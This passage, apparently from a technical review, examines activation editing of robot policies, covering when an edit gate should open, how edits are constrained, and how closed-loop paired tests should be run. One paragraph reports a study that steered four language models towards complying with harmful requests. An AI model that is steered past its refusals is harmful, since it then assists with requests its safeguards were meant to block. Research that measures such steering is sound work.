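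An early version of the gate opened in all 50 runs, with a false-positive rate of 86 per cent, and 39 runs succeeded. The final gate cut the false-positive rate to 12 per cent but did not improve the success rate. It still opened in 42 of 50 runs, and a single badly timed edit may spoil a grasp.

The other comparisons look similar. With all four kinds of disturbance on tasks 0 to 2, SmolVLA succeeded in 73 of 90 runs without SHIELD and 71 of 90 with either of two SHIELD settings. On tasks 2 to 4, 25 of 30 runs succeeded with a gate that also checked the proposed actions, compared with 28 of 30 without it.

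The report's abstract gives success-rate gains of "up to +0.50" on individual tasks, but no results table contains a gain that large. The largest in the per-task table is 0.10, or one run in ten. If the 0.50 also comes from ten runs per condition, a task with a true success rate of 70 per cent would show a gain that large by chance about once in 80 comparisons. The students tried many combinations of gate and task, so one large gain is weak evidence that the edit works.

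They attribute the disappointing average to the gate and propose a formula for the expected benefit. The formula is the chance that the gate opens if the state is recoverable, times the gain from a rescue, minus the chance that it opens if the state is safe, times the harm. It omits how common each kind of state is, which matters a great deal when 43 of 50 runs need no help.

### Can the action expert undo damage to the image?

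The students also argue that SHIELD works only for some kinds of disturbance. Blur or a shifted camera distorts the vision encoder's output before it reaches the action expert, so an edit in the action expert can't restore what the encoder lost. They say action and joint noise affects the action expert's own inputs, where SHIELD can correct it.

Their closed-loop results don't show this pattern. SHIELD scored 10 points below the base policy under action noise, where it should have helped, and 2 points below it across all disturbances. The tables don't list separate success rates for blur or a shifted camera. The students also measured how widely activations spread during each kind of failure and found the spread was wider under action noise. At layer 13 the difference was about 10 on a scale that runs to 480. A wider spread also doesn't show that an edit can correct the failure.

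The architecture doesn't support such a clean division either. Shukor and colleagues feed the robot's joint state into the vision-language model. With cross-attention, the better of the two designs they tested for this, success on LIBERO was 80.3 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent when they fed the state to the action expert. Joint noise can therefore also affect processing before the action expert, although the students say that only the action expert receives the joint state. If the action noise is added to the executed commands, as its name suggests, it reaches the network only through later observations, including camera images.

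Lee and colleagues provide a better test, also on SmolVLA. When the camera image changes abruptly, their method, SALT, adjusts the attention keys in the action expert, which help determine what information the expert takes from the vision-language model. Everything before the action expert stays frozen. SALT raised the success rate from 43.9 to 53.2 per cent across five kinds of image corruption that began during a run, and from 25 to 43 per cent under Gaussian blur, so a correction in the action expert can undo some of the damage.

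SALT temporarily changes weights, but its update has the same effect as multiplying the key activations by a matrix, so an activation editor could in principle do the same. SALT differs in using the policy's own earlier plan as its source of information. SmolVLA predicts 50 actions and executes eight in these tests, so 42 planned actions remain from before the image changed. SALT adjusts the keys until the new prediction moves closer to that plan. Substituting a plan from another run brought no improvement. When the image was corrupted from the start, no clean plan existed, and success barely changed (32.5 per cent without SALT and 32.9 with it).

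The students are right that an edit can't recreate information the policy no longer has, but their conclusion about image damage is too broad. A later layer can use information from before the damage, or make better use of what the distorted image still contains. SHIELD's monitor looks at a window of past activations, so its editor might also have had some information from before the damage.

### Training a gate on the benefit

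A failure detector can choose better moments to intervene than chance. Chen compared handovers to a stronger policy triggered by an activation probe with handovers at random moments and with a schedule that used the stronger policy equally often but did not depend on the probe. The probe's handovers rescued 65 of 646 failing runs, compared with 33 for random moments and 30 for the schedule.

The setting was odd, though, because both policies did far worse than in other reported results. The weaker policy, SmolVLA, succeeded in 7.7 per cent of runs on a LIBERO suite where Shukor and colleagues report 90 per cent. Running the stronger policy throughout gave 36 per cent, compared with about 95 per cent in Chen's pilot. The advantage over the blind schedule also roughly halved when Chen substituted repeat runs of the same cases. Returning the weaker policy to an earlier state and letting it retry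 rescued 15.5 per cent of failures, more than the 10.1 per cent rescued by handing over to the stronger policy.

What a gate should really predict is the benefit of opening:

V = P(success with the edit) − P(success without it),

with both probabilities starting from the current state. The risk of failure without the edit only sets an upper limit on V. Suppose a cup has rolled out of reach, and the robot will fail 90 per cent of the time with or without the edit. The risk is 0.90 and the benefit is zero. In another state, the robot would succeed 60 per cent of the time alone and 85 per cent with the edit, so the risk is 0.40 and the benefit is 0.25. SHIELD's gate would open in the first case and stay closed in the second.

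Developers can't get V from ordinary recordings because each run shows the outcome either with the edit or without it. They need to run the policy both ways from the same saved simulator state. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates robot alarms this way and treats recoverability as dependent on both the state and the available interventions. One editor may be able to recover from a state that another can't, so a gate trained with one editor may need new data when the editor changes. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) also restores the simulator to an earlier state, tries a proposed correction and lets the policy continue.

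One pair of runs per state gives a very noisy label. If the unedited run succeeds with probability 0.60 and the edited run with probability 0.85, the edited run alone succeeds in 34 per cent of pairs, the unedited run alone in 9 per cent, and the other 57 per cent are ties. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) found similar noise with software agents. When the labelling was repeated three times with one continuation per option, the best option changed at 345 of 725 saved states. A gate can average out some of this noise by learning from many similar states, but that takes a lot of simulation. Running four continuations with the edit and four without from each of 1,000 states would mean 8,000 partial runs, compared with the 5,117 full runs that the SHIELD students recorded.

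The choice of training states also affects when a gate opens. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) describes two gates trained on human corrections of a robot. One was trained on states during the corrections and opened in none of ten new runs without a human. The other was trained on states just before the corrections, when the policy was still in control, and opened in all ten. For an activation editor, the saved states should likewise come from moments when the gate would have to open or stay closed, including moments shortly after an earlier edit.

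Before such a gate takes control, developers can let a simple rule trigger the edits while the gate only predicts their benefit. RAIL, the method in *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026), starts this way when choosing where to intervene in training runs. On a real robot, developers can't restore the exact state of a half-finished grasp to compare what happens with and without the edit. Instead, whenever the gate would open, the system could choose at random, with equal probability, whether to apply the edit or leave the policy alone. The difference in success rate between the two groups estimates the edit's average benefit at the moments the gate selects, and developers can use the recorded activations to train the gate to predict when that benefit is larger or smaller.

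## Keeping edits close to the activations seen in training

A well-timed edit can still make a policy fail if the later layers receive an activation unlike any they processed in training. Training constrains a network's output only for the activations that occur during it. Suppose two numbers in an activation, x₁ and x₂, are always equal during training, and the policy has to output their sum. Weights of 1 and 1 do this, and so do weights of 51 and −49, because 51x − 49x = 2x when both numbers equal x. But an edit that raises x₁ alone by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1 with the first pair of weights and by 5.1 with the second. Nonlinear layers add other risks, such as the edit activating a neuron that was inactive throughout training.

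Policies sometimes respond smoothly to edits. When Buurmeijer and colleagues shifted the activations of π0 and π0-FAST along their probe directions over 50 LIBERO episodes, the average command changed gradually in all six continuous action dimensions. But an average can hide erratic individual steps, so designers limit the edit in advance in several ways.

### Limits on length, direction and dimension

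The cheapest constraint is a cap on the edit's length. If δ is the proposed edit and ε the longest one allowed, the module applies

δ′ = δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖).

This requires no data, but it treats all directions alike. In the example above, raising both numbers by 0.07 and raising x₁ alone by 0.1 are edits of almost the same length, but the first produces an ordinary activation and the second produces one that never occurred.

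A second constraint preserves the norm, the length of the activation itself:

x′ = ‖x‖ (x + δ)/‖x + δ‖.

The edit then only rotates the activation. This makes sense if an activation's meaning depends mostly on its direction and little on its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested this on seven language models in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. Probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity did about as well on the direction alone as on the full activation, while probes that used only the length did little better than chance.

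But keeping the length fixed can still do harm. Aparin and Gaintseva varied angle and length separately, with

x′ = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) v),

where r is the original length, s the steering direction and v the direction of everything else in the activation. The number γ sets how closely the result aligns with s, and β = 1 preserves the norm. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 improved perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. The effect on the steered concept varied by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Since 1.2 was the largest value they tried and the best at this strength, the optimum may be higher still.

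With β = 1 and γ = 0.7, the rest of the activation has a length of only 0.71r, whereas adding a vector along s would leave that length unchanged. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that the rotation removes information needed for fluent text. Another explanation is possible in models that rescale the input to each layer. Rescaling removes the activation's length from the next layer's input, but the length still determines how much later layers' contributions count when they are added to the activation.

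A third constraint confines the edit to a subspace. If the columns of U are the k directions in which recorded activations vary most, then

x′ = x + UUᵀδ.

SHIELD's editor works this way with 48 directions. The projection removes movement in rarely used directions, but some combinations of the remaining directions may still not have occurred in training. The directions in which activations vary most may also not control the output. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, by Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), gives an example from the language model Llama 3.1, which had to name the day a given number of days after another. When they set the activation's 64 main components to their average for a different target day, that day became the model's top answer for 29 per cent of the pairs they tried. Replacing all 4,096 numbers in the activation raised this to 76 per cent.

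A fourth option is to change only a few features of a sparse autoencoder:

x′ = x + Σⱼ Δℓⱼ dⱼ,

where Δℓⱼ is the change in feature j, dⱼ is its vector, and the sum covers a short list of selected features. The editor then has few numbers to control, but it can still switch on features that never occurred together.

This formula adds only the change to the original activation, which avoids the autoencoder's reconstruction error. That error was harmless in the drone policy but severe in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, where Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained an autoencoder on π0.5's activations averaged over its 50 action tokens. The autoencoder explained over 95 per cent of the variance, yet writing its reconstructions back into the policy cut success on LIBERO from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent. Averaging removes the differences between tokens, which the policy needs to tell approaching an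 object from handling it. In the original OpenVLA, inserting an autoencoder at any layer except the last reduced success to zero, because small errors were enough to make the policy select the wrong action tokens.

### Distance adjusted for spread

A subspace either allows a direction or forbids it. A penalty scaled by the spread of the data makes this gradual. With Σ as the covariance matrix of recorded activations, the squared spread-adjusted distance, known as the squared Mahalanobis distance, is

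D² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

When the numbers in an activation vary independently, this is the sum of the squared changes, each divided by that number's variance. Suppose a probe with weights W has to register a shift of c. The edit with the smallest D² is

δ = c ΣW/(WᵀΣW).

The edit changes each activation in proportion to its covariance with the probe's estimate in the recordings. The vector ΣW contains these covariances. The least-norm edit is the special case in which Σ is the identity matrix.

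Suppose W = (1, 1), the two numbers have variances of 4 and 0.01, and the required shift is 1. The shortest edit is (0.5, 0.5). It moves the second number by 0.5, which is five times its standard deviation of 0.1, so D² is about 25. The edit (0.998, 0.002) is 41 per cent longer, but it moves the first number by only half a standard deviation and barely changes the second, so its D² is 0.25.

In practice, Σ is estimated from a limited number of recordings. For an activation with 1,024 numbers, Σ has an inverse only if there are more than 1,024 recordings, and neighbouring steps of one run add little new information. A common remedy is to add a constant λ to every variance. With λ = 1, the best edit in the example becomes (0.83, 0.17), and as λ grows it moves back toward (0.5, 0.5).

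More data doesn't help if the activations form a shape that a covariance matrix can't describe. For example, language models represent the days of the week roughly as a circle. The centre of the circle is the average of all the days, so its distance from the average is zero, even though no activation lies there. A robot policy could have the same problem with the angle from which a gripper approaches a mug.

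For language models, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* for penalising exactly the opposite directions. If every other concept corresponds to some direction f, an edit δ changes the reading of that concept by f·δ. The average of the squared changes is δᵀMδ, where M is the average of ffᵀ. Nobody has a full list of the concepts, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate M from recorded activations, which makes it equal to Σ if the average activation is zero. Movement along a high-variance direction is then heavily penalised, because many concepts presumably use that direction. Their method, also called COAST but unrelated to the conceptor filter, minimises δᵀMδ for a fixed activation length and a fixed alignment with the target.

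Without those two conditions, the example gives:

| What the edit minimises | Edit | Length | D² | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 25 | 1.00 |
| Spread-adjusted distance | (0.998, 0.002) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 3.98 |
| Collateral damage | (0.002, 0.998) | 1.00 | 100 | 0.01 |

The two criteria guard against different failures. If the first number encodes where the mug is, the second row's edit produces an ordinary activation that encodes the wrong position. The third row's edit leaves the encoded position unchanged but moves the other number ten standard deviations from its usual value.

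Nguyen and colleagues steered four language models towards complying with harmful requests and tested them on six benchmarks. On one of the models, the correlation between collateral damage and accuracy was below −0.9 on every benchmark. This is weaker support than the size of the correlation suggests, because they varied the steering strength, and stronger steering both increases the damage and lowers accuracy. Almost any measure of the edit's size would correlate with accuracy in such data.

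A fairer test compares the weighted method with plain rotation towards the target, which ignores the covariance. Averaged over the four models, the weighted method's rate of harmful compliance was 0.5 percentage points higher than plain rotation's, and its benchmark accuracy was 0.1 points higher. The paper's headline accuracy advantage of up to 20 per cent is over adding a vector. Plain rotation does about as well as the weighted method, so the weighting can explain little of that advantage.

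### Repair by a generative model, and curved paths

A generative model can learn the shape of the activations without assuming that it is an ellipsoid or a flat subspace. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They trained it by flow matching, the method that π0's action expert uses for movements, on a billion activations from one middle layer of a language model. To repair an edited activation x′, they first mix it with random noise ε,

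z = (1 − t)x′ + tε,

and then let the model remove the noise in 20 steps. They used t = 0.5. A larger t gives the model more freedom to correct the edit but also erases more of it.

The repaired activations gave a better trade-off between fluency and expression of the steered concept in tests with autoencoder features, personality traits and sentiment. The benefit was greatest when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation. Repair may therefore help less with robot policies when edits change an activation by a few per cent.

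Repair also alters information that the edit did not change. If the numbers in an activation were independent and normally distributed, half the variance after repair at t = 0.5 would be new noise, and a number five standard deviations from the mean would end up about 3.5 from it on average. In real activations the numbers depend on one another, so the model can infer much of what the noise hides. When Luo and colleagues repaired unedited activations, the prediction loss of Llama 3.1 8B rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for reconstructions by a sparse autoencoder. It is unknown whether a robot could tolerate an equivalent increase in error during a grasp.

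This also takes a lot of computation. The generative model for this 8-billion-parameter language model has 3.4 billion parameters, so running it for 20 steps takes about eight times as much arithmetic per token as running the language model. A drone policy with an activation of 30 numbers would need only a tiny generative model.

Oozeer and colleagues plan a path that follows the shape of the activations, instead of repairing an edit afterwards. On the weekday circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts through the empty interior, but a curved path can go around it. They train an encoder to place activations far apart when the model's answers differ and close together when the answers are similar, then compute the shortest path in the resulting geometry. The scores in the table measure how much the answers along each path differ from those the model normally gives, so a lower score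 means more natural behaviour.

| Task | Possible answers | Curved path | Better of two baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.0085 | 0.101 |
| Months | 12 | 0.046 | 0.112 |
| Letters | 22 | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Ages | 91 | 0.531 | 0.188 |

The baselines are a straight line and a curve through the labelled averages. Both change only the 64 main components, whereas the learned path replaces the whole activation, so its good results for weekdays and months may not come from its curvature. None of the 22 encoder runs confined to the 64 components steered the model. Testing a straight path through all 4,096 numbers in the activation would distinguish the effect of curvature from that of replacing the whole activation, but Oozeer and colleagues leave this to future work. The weekday result is also based on only 49 distinct questions, each in 21 wordings.

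Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) limit side effects differently in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, which covers text and image models. A classifier gives each token a score h between 0 and 1, and the new activation is (1 − h) times the original plus h times the edited one. One version is also trained with a penalty on any change to a control set of ordinary inputs. This protects inputs that need no edit, but it doesn't bring a full-strength edit any closer to the activations that later layers received in training.

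### Tests on robot policies

The robot studies cover only part of this list.

| Constraint | Evidence from robot policies |
|---|---|
| Cap on length | Common; OpenVLA's success collapsed at the largest strength that Babu and colleagues tried |
| Preserved norm | No test |
| Subspace | SHIELD uses one but has no comparison with unrestricted edits |
| Few SAE features | 98.5% of drone runs free of collisions, against 66.6% when the editor controlled all 30 numbers directly |
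| Spread-adjusted penalty | No direct test; conceptor filters use the spread to rescale the activation |
| Generative repair | No test; compressing drone activations with a plain autoencoder increased collisions almost sevenfold |

The language-model results are a weak guide to the missing entries, because an occasional odd word has little effect on fluency or benchmark scores, while one bad command can make a robot tip over a cup. Policies also differ in how much they depend on the exact activation, as the autoencoder results for the drone and π0.5 show.

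### Familiar activations that are wrong for the scene

Even a perfect test of whether an activation is typical would miss an important kind of error, in which a typical activation belongs to the wrong task. Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations while it carried out one task, then inserted them while the robot faced another. The policy had produced all of these activations itself. In 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes the robot followed the recorded movements, and its success rate on the new task fell sharply.

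The figure is less surprising given that Grant and colleagues overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the action expert. If the numbering starts at zero, layer 17 is the last of its 18 layers. Replacing the activations there nearly determines the command, so we learn little from the result about how π0.5 represents a task. But it does show that the final stage of a policy can work normally, on ordinary activations, and still produce the wrong movement.

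The same happened on a real UR10e arm. Grant and colleagues moved the target block 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording, but the arm still reached to the old position in all 50 trials. It picked up the wrong block if one was there and otherwise closed its gripper on nothing.

Recorded activations can also help, provided they fit the task. When π0.5 received an empty instruction, its success rate on one LIBERO suite fell from 90 to 6 per cent. Inserting vision-language backbone activations recorded with the correct instruction raised it to 80 per cent. These activations were no more typical than the ones that sent the robot to the wrong place, but they contained the right information for the task.

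The drone experiments complicate this, because false information helps there. Das and colleagues insert pre-crash predictions that resemble the activations the later layers received in training but are false about the scene, and these edits prevent most collisions. Predicting the drone's own motion as well should have brought the activation even closer to those seen in training, since all 30 numbers would then describe the same future moment, but the drones crashed far more often than with no edit. Which facts an edit falsifies seems to matter more than how closely the activation resembles those seen in training.

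The test with stored activations supports the same conclusion. Real activations from other flights prevented fewer collisions than activations predicted from the current flight, even though the network had never produced those exact predicted vectors. The predictions preserve more of what is specific to the current scene.

Requiring an edited activation to be typical for the current observation would forbid every edit to a deterministic policy, which produces exactly one activation for each observation. A workable alternative would be to list the facts that must stay true, such as the drone's tilt or the gripper's position, and measure the spread only among activations recorded when those facts were the same. Directions that encode the tilt would then have almost no variance, so D² would be very large for any edit along them. Other directions, such as those for obstacle distance, could still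 be edited.

Policies that start from random noise offer a simpler way to limit edits. π0 can run its action expert several times on one observation, each time with different noise, to produce a range of activations and movements. An edit that stays within this range should produce a movement close to one the policy might have made anyway. But such an edit can't correct the robot when every movement in the range is wrong. For generative repair, Luo and colleagues suggest conditioning the model on the original activation, which would also tie the result to the current input. None of these groups has tested such a constraint on a robot.

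### Small edits and large movements

No limit on the activations puts a limit on where the robot goes. Suppose each edit shifts the robot by b, and the policy and the physics together multiply any existing deviation e by a factor a at every step:

eₜ₊₁ = aeₜ + b

With a shift of b = 1 mm at each step, the deviation after 100 steps depends almost entirely on a. If the policy corrects a tenth of the deviation at each step, as in the earlier gripper-height example, a = 0.9 and the deviation levels off at 10 mm. If nothing corrects it, a = 1 and it reaches 100 mm. At a = 1.05, where each deviation makes the next one larger, it reaches 2.6 m.

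The factors a and b also change during a task. Jeong and colleagues make their steering direction depend on the robot's state because the same change in action can have different physical effects in different states. Lowering a gripper by an extra centimetre is harmless in free space but can crush something on the table. Near a pillar, a tiny change in thrust may determine which side a drone passes on and greatly change the rest of its flight.

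CLAE provides direct evidence that bounding the edits isn't enough to prevent collisions. In the formation task, one version collided in every run despite having the same limits on its gains and offsets as the successful one. In the surveillance-camera task, when Das and colleagues tested a version that could only add offsets of at most 0.1 to the selected features, the share of collision-free runs fell from 99.1 to 45.8 per cent. They offer no formal guarantee of safety or stability for the edited drones, and limits on the edits alone couldn't provide one.

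## Testing corrections in closed loop

Even when an edit stays within set limits, developers have to run the edited policy from start to finish to find out whether the robot does its job better. In such a run, the policy's own actions determine what it observes next. Offline scoring requires far fewer resources. Developers feed recorded observations to the policy, compute each action with and without the edit, and compare the results with what a demonstrator did. But an offline score can't measure effects that build up during a run.

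Suppose an edit pushes the gripper sideways by d at every step, and the policy corrects 5 per cent of any deviation x:

x(t+1) = 0.95x(t) + d

As in the earlier gripper-height example, the deviation settles where the push and the correction cancel, here at x = 20d. With d = 0.5 mm, the gripper is off by 0.5 mm after one step, 6.4 mm after 20 steps and eventually 10 mm, which may be enough to miss a handle. In an offline test, every recorded observation shows the arm where the demonstrator put it, so the deviation restarts from zero at each step and always measures 0.5 mm.

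A harmful edit and a fairly harmless one can also have similar average offline errors. If the pushes are independent and random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 mm, they mostly cancel out, and the gripper's deviation has a standard deviation of 0.5/√(1 − 0.95²), or 1.6 mm. The constant push has about the same offline error but moves the gripper about six times as far.

### Good offline scores, bad runs

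Recordings also leave out situations in which policies fail. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy to put a ball in a basket with a low-cost arm, and compared their errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with their results in 930 real runs. A version of Diffusion Policy had the lowest offline error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs. In 96 per cent of its runs, the arm never left its rest position. The demonstrations couldn't reveal this problem because the demonstrator always moved.

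Part of that mismatch comes from scoring the policies over different numbers of steps. Cowling scored both SmolVLA and π0.5 over 50 steps, so comparing those two is fairer. With 200 training demonstrations, their offline errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38 per cent of runs and π0.5 in 73 per cent. Nearly all of the difference came from runs in which SmolVLA's arm never started moving. Offline error was more useful once the arm was moving, and SmolVLA checkpoints with lower error then tended to succeed more often (rank correlation −0.81).

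A correction can go wrong in the same way. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) edited the weights of π0.5 rather than its activations, but the lesson applies to both. They told the robot to put a cube and then a banana in a bowl, and it kept dropping the cube on the way. A clearer wording fixed this, so they computed a weight change that would make the policy process the original instruction like the clearer one. They checked each version of the edit on 21 recorded moments when the policy had wrongly let go.

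One version, which changed only the final layer that outputs the actions, prevented 19 of the 21 releases offline. In complete runs it succeeded 0 times out of 64, compared with 5 for the unedited policy, because in 94 per cent of runs it closed the gripper in the first action chunk, before the arm had reached anything. Another version came closest offline to the actions the policy produces with the clearer wording, but in complete runs it succeeded 43 times, compared with 55 for a simpler edit.

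Conversely, an input change can alter many individual actions but do relatively little harm to the outcome. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, blurring old camera images considerably changed the immediate decisions of a policy called CorrectNav. With 90 per cent of the old images blurred, its success rate fell from 56 to 36 per cent. AwareVLN's decisions were less sensitive to blurring, but its success rate fell more, from 58 to 16 per cent.

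### A paired protocol

A sound test starts every comparison from the same scene, usually by giving the simulator the same random seed, and includes more than two kinds of run:

| Run | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Base policy | Reference |
| Base policy again, with nothing changed | How often outcomes change by chance |
| Base policy with the edit | Rescues and breakages |
| Random edit of the same size, at the same moments | Whether the direction of the edit matters |
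| A simple alternative, such as moving the arm back | Whether the editor is worth its complexity |

The second row is a placebo, needed because runs with the same seed can still have different outcomes. In Abbas and Seraj's simulator, about a third of paired runs had different outcomes even with the same weights. This variation may not show in the totals. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes three identical runs of 51 tasks with 30, 30 and 31 successes, although 20 of the tasks changed outcome between runs. Someone who saw only the tasks that went from failure to success could easily attribute those successes to an edit.

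Abbas and Seraj got a clear result with their main edit, which they developed on 32 practice seeds, froze, and then tested on 128 new ones. The edit raised successes from 27 to 106, rescuing 81 runs and breaking 2. On the first 64 of these seeds, the edited policy succeeded 50 times, while a policy with a weight change of the same size in random directions succeeded 9 times. The unedited policy, tested twice, succeeded 13 and 9 times. By contrast, an edit meant to improve cube stacking rescued 17 of 64 runs but broke 13, so it would have looked useful if only the rescues had been reported.

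Testing on new seeds matters because developers choose the layer, strength and threshold that did best on the old seeds, and some of that advantage is luck. Separate test seeds are not enough if a developer keeps reusing them after disappointing results.

Experiments that restore a saved simulator state to make pairs identical up to the first edit need to check that the restored state is accurate. Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, found that restored states in the CALVIN simulator could be off by up to 1 cm, so he instead restarted the simulator and replayed all the actions up to the chosen moment. To check this method, he replayed 293 runs without changing anything, and 283 matched the originals bit for bit. The same check would suit any gate whose training depends on continuing from saved states.

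Most tests stop at the first success, so they can't show whether a correction makes the next task harder. CALVIN can, because it gives the robot five instructions in a row. When Pakdamansavoji changed the scene during one instruction, policies that still completed it were 5 to 17 percentage points less likely to complete the next. That experiment didn't edit activations, but an edit could likewise rescue a grasp and leave the arm or the objects badly placed for the next instruction.

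### How many pairs

Pairs in which both runs succeed or both fail do not affect the difference in success rate, so McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, uses only the pairs that disagree. If the edit does nothing, each of these is equally likely to be a rescue or a breakage. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), success rose from 25 to 29 out of 100 after one change to a robot system, with 7 rescues and 3 breakages. Ten fair coin tosses split at least that unevenly 34 per cent of the time, so the gain could easily be chance.

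Let ψ be the share of pairs that disagree and δ the true difference in success rate. To detect the difference in 80 per cent of experiments, with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, a developer needs

n = (1.96√ψ + 0.842√(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

pairs. For a difference of 5 percentage points and 20 per cent disagreement, this gives (0.877 + 0.374)²/0.0025, or about 626 pairs. Of these, about 78 would be rescues and 47 breakages.

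| Pairs that disagree | 5-point difference | 10-point difference | 20-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 626 | 155 | 37 |
| 40% | 1,254 | 312 | 77 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, which fails when several pairs share a scene. Ten repeats of 60 scenes contain less information than 600 different scenes. To get a confidence interval that accounts for this, developers can use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws scenes at random from the results, with replacement, and recomputes the difference. Each draw has to keep all repeats of a scene together.

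Pairing saves the most trials when the two runs in a pair usually have the same outcome. On language-model benchmarks, where outcomes depend heavily on the question, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that a paired test typically needs less than half as many cases as an unpaired one. Pairing helps less with robot policies that sample their actions at random.

### A learned corrector against a simple retreat

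*Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied most of this protocol to a correction system for a frozen π0.5. Its corrector takes over the robot's joints instead of editing activations, but the same protocol works for both because it compares only the outcomes of runs with and without a correction.

The experiments used four tasks from RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots. A monitor raised an alarm if the arms almost stopped moving after a successful run would normally have finished. In 400 runs without intervention, it caught all 208 failures but also went off in 18 per cent of the successes.

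To train the corrector, Sheng and colleagues had a motion planner with access to the simulator's exact state attempt a rescue after each alarm. This produced 175 rescues on three of the four tasks. They then returned to each alarm and ran three branches three times each. In two branches the policy continued alone, and in the third the rescue was applied. They kept a rescue if its branch succeeded at least once and each of the other two succeeded at most once. This left 87 rescues, and they added 29 from the fourth task.

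The corrector is a small network that takes 14 joint angles as input, and no images. After an alarm, it controls the arms for 40 steps and then returns control to π0.5. Sheng and colleagues tested it on 324 new scenes per task, with three pairs per scene, which makes 972 pairs per task and 3,888 in all.

| Task | Base success | Change in points (95% interval) | Failures rescued: corrector / re-run | Successes broken: corrector / re-run |
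|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | 54.0% | +13.5 (9.4 to 17.7) | 63.5% / 43.2% | 29.1% / 36.8% |
| Rotate a QR code | 60.8% | +0.6 (−2.9 to 4.2) | 40.7% / 43.3% | 25.2% / 27.9% |
| Place an object to the left of another | 38.3% | +2.3 (−1.0 to 5.6) | 22.5% / 20.8% | 30.4% / 33.6% |
| Place an object to the right of another | 34.0% | −0.8 (−4.3 to 2.5) | 21.5% / 21.5% | 44.2% / 41.8% |

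The corrector clearly helps on the hammer task and has no detectable effect on the others. Even on the hammer task, re-running the base policy without the corrector succeeds in 43.2 per cent of the cases where it first failed, so about two thirds of the apparent rescue rate would occur anyway. The overall gain of 13.5 points is still real, because re-running alone turns as many successes into failures as it does failures into successes, which leaves the success rate unchanged on average.

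In the re-runs, sharing a scene also reduced the noise only a little. On the hammer task, one run succeeded and the other failed in about 40 per cent of the placebo pairs. With two unrelated runs and a success rate of 54 per cent, this would happen 50 per cent of the time, so pairing reduces the number of runs needed by only about a fifth.

Sheng and colleagues then replaced the corrector with simpler actions on the hammer task. Pausing the arms, or always sending the same command, changed success by less than two points. A scripted retreat, which moved the arms back to where they had been 120 steps earlier, raised success by 14.9 points when the monitor triggered it and by 15.3 points when a timer did. On these numbers, the learned corrector adds nothing beyond moving the arms back and letting the policy try again.

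A small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference between two methods. Before the test, Sheng and colleagues therefore decided to call two methods equivalent only if the 90 per cent interval for their difference lay entirely within ±5 points. When they compared final success rates, the timer and retreat was 0.7 points ahead of the corrector, with an interval from −2.6 to +4.0, which meets the condition. When they compared gains over the base runs from the same session, the lead was 1.9 points and the interval extended beyond the margin. A second round also did not consistently show equivalence. They conclude that they detected no difference, and the estimates make a large advantage for either method unlikely.

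They had good reason to look at both comparisons. Over eleven sessions with identical code and the same 324 hammer pairs, the base policy's success rate varied by up to 14.5 points, which is more than the corrector's effect. If the pairs were independent, chance alone would produce a range of about 9 points. They found no cause for the rest. Someone who ran the base policy one week and the edited policy the next could mistake this variation for an improvement.

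Selecting the rescues carefully made little difference either. A corrector trained on all 175 rescues was within the margin of one trained on the chosen 87, and so were two trained on random sets of 87. The gain also depended on which data Sheng and colleagues used for tuning. It averaged 6.9 points over the tasks in an earlier test on 768 development pairs, but 3.9 on the new scenes.

The study covers one policy in one simulator, and the comparison with the retreat rests mainly on a single task. A corrector without images can't respond to where the hammer is, so one that uses the policy's activations might do better. But a stalled arm seems to need little more than a second approach, so the retreat is a useful baseline for activation editors meant to free stuck robots. It would be even simpler to wait for the run to fail, reset the scene and start again. At the measured re-run rate, that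 would add about 0.46 × 43.2, or 19.9 points, if the robot could recognise its failure and put the objects back.

### Selected failures, fixed seeds and weak policies

Many studies test a correction only on cases where the base policy failed. If the policy samples its actions, this guarantees an apparent gain, because some of those cases would succeed on a second try without the correction. In the real-world AwareVLN trials, success rose from 37.2 to 74.4 per cent under this kind of test. If second tries without the correction had worked as often as they did on the hammer task, success would still have reached 64 per cent.

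Testing a correction only on failures biases the result, even in a deterministic simulator, where repeating a failed run can't succeed by luck. The base policy would collide again on all 2,600 drone configurations that Das and colleagues selected for collisions. A placebo edit that changes nothing would therefore prevent none of them, even if any small disturbance would have prevented some. Selecting failures also leaves no successes for the edit to break. A fair test adds ordinary cases in their natural proportion and uses random edits to measure the effect of disturbance alone.

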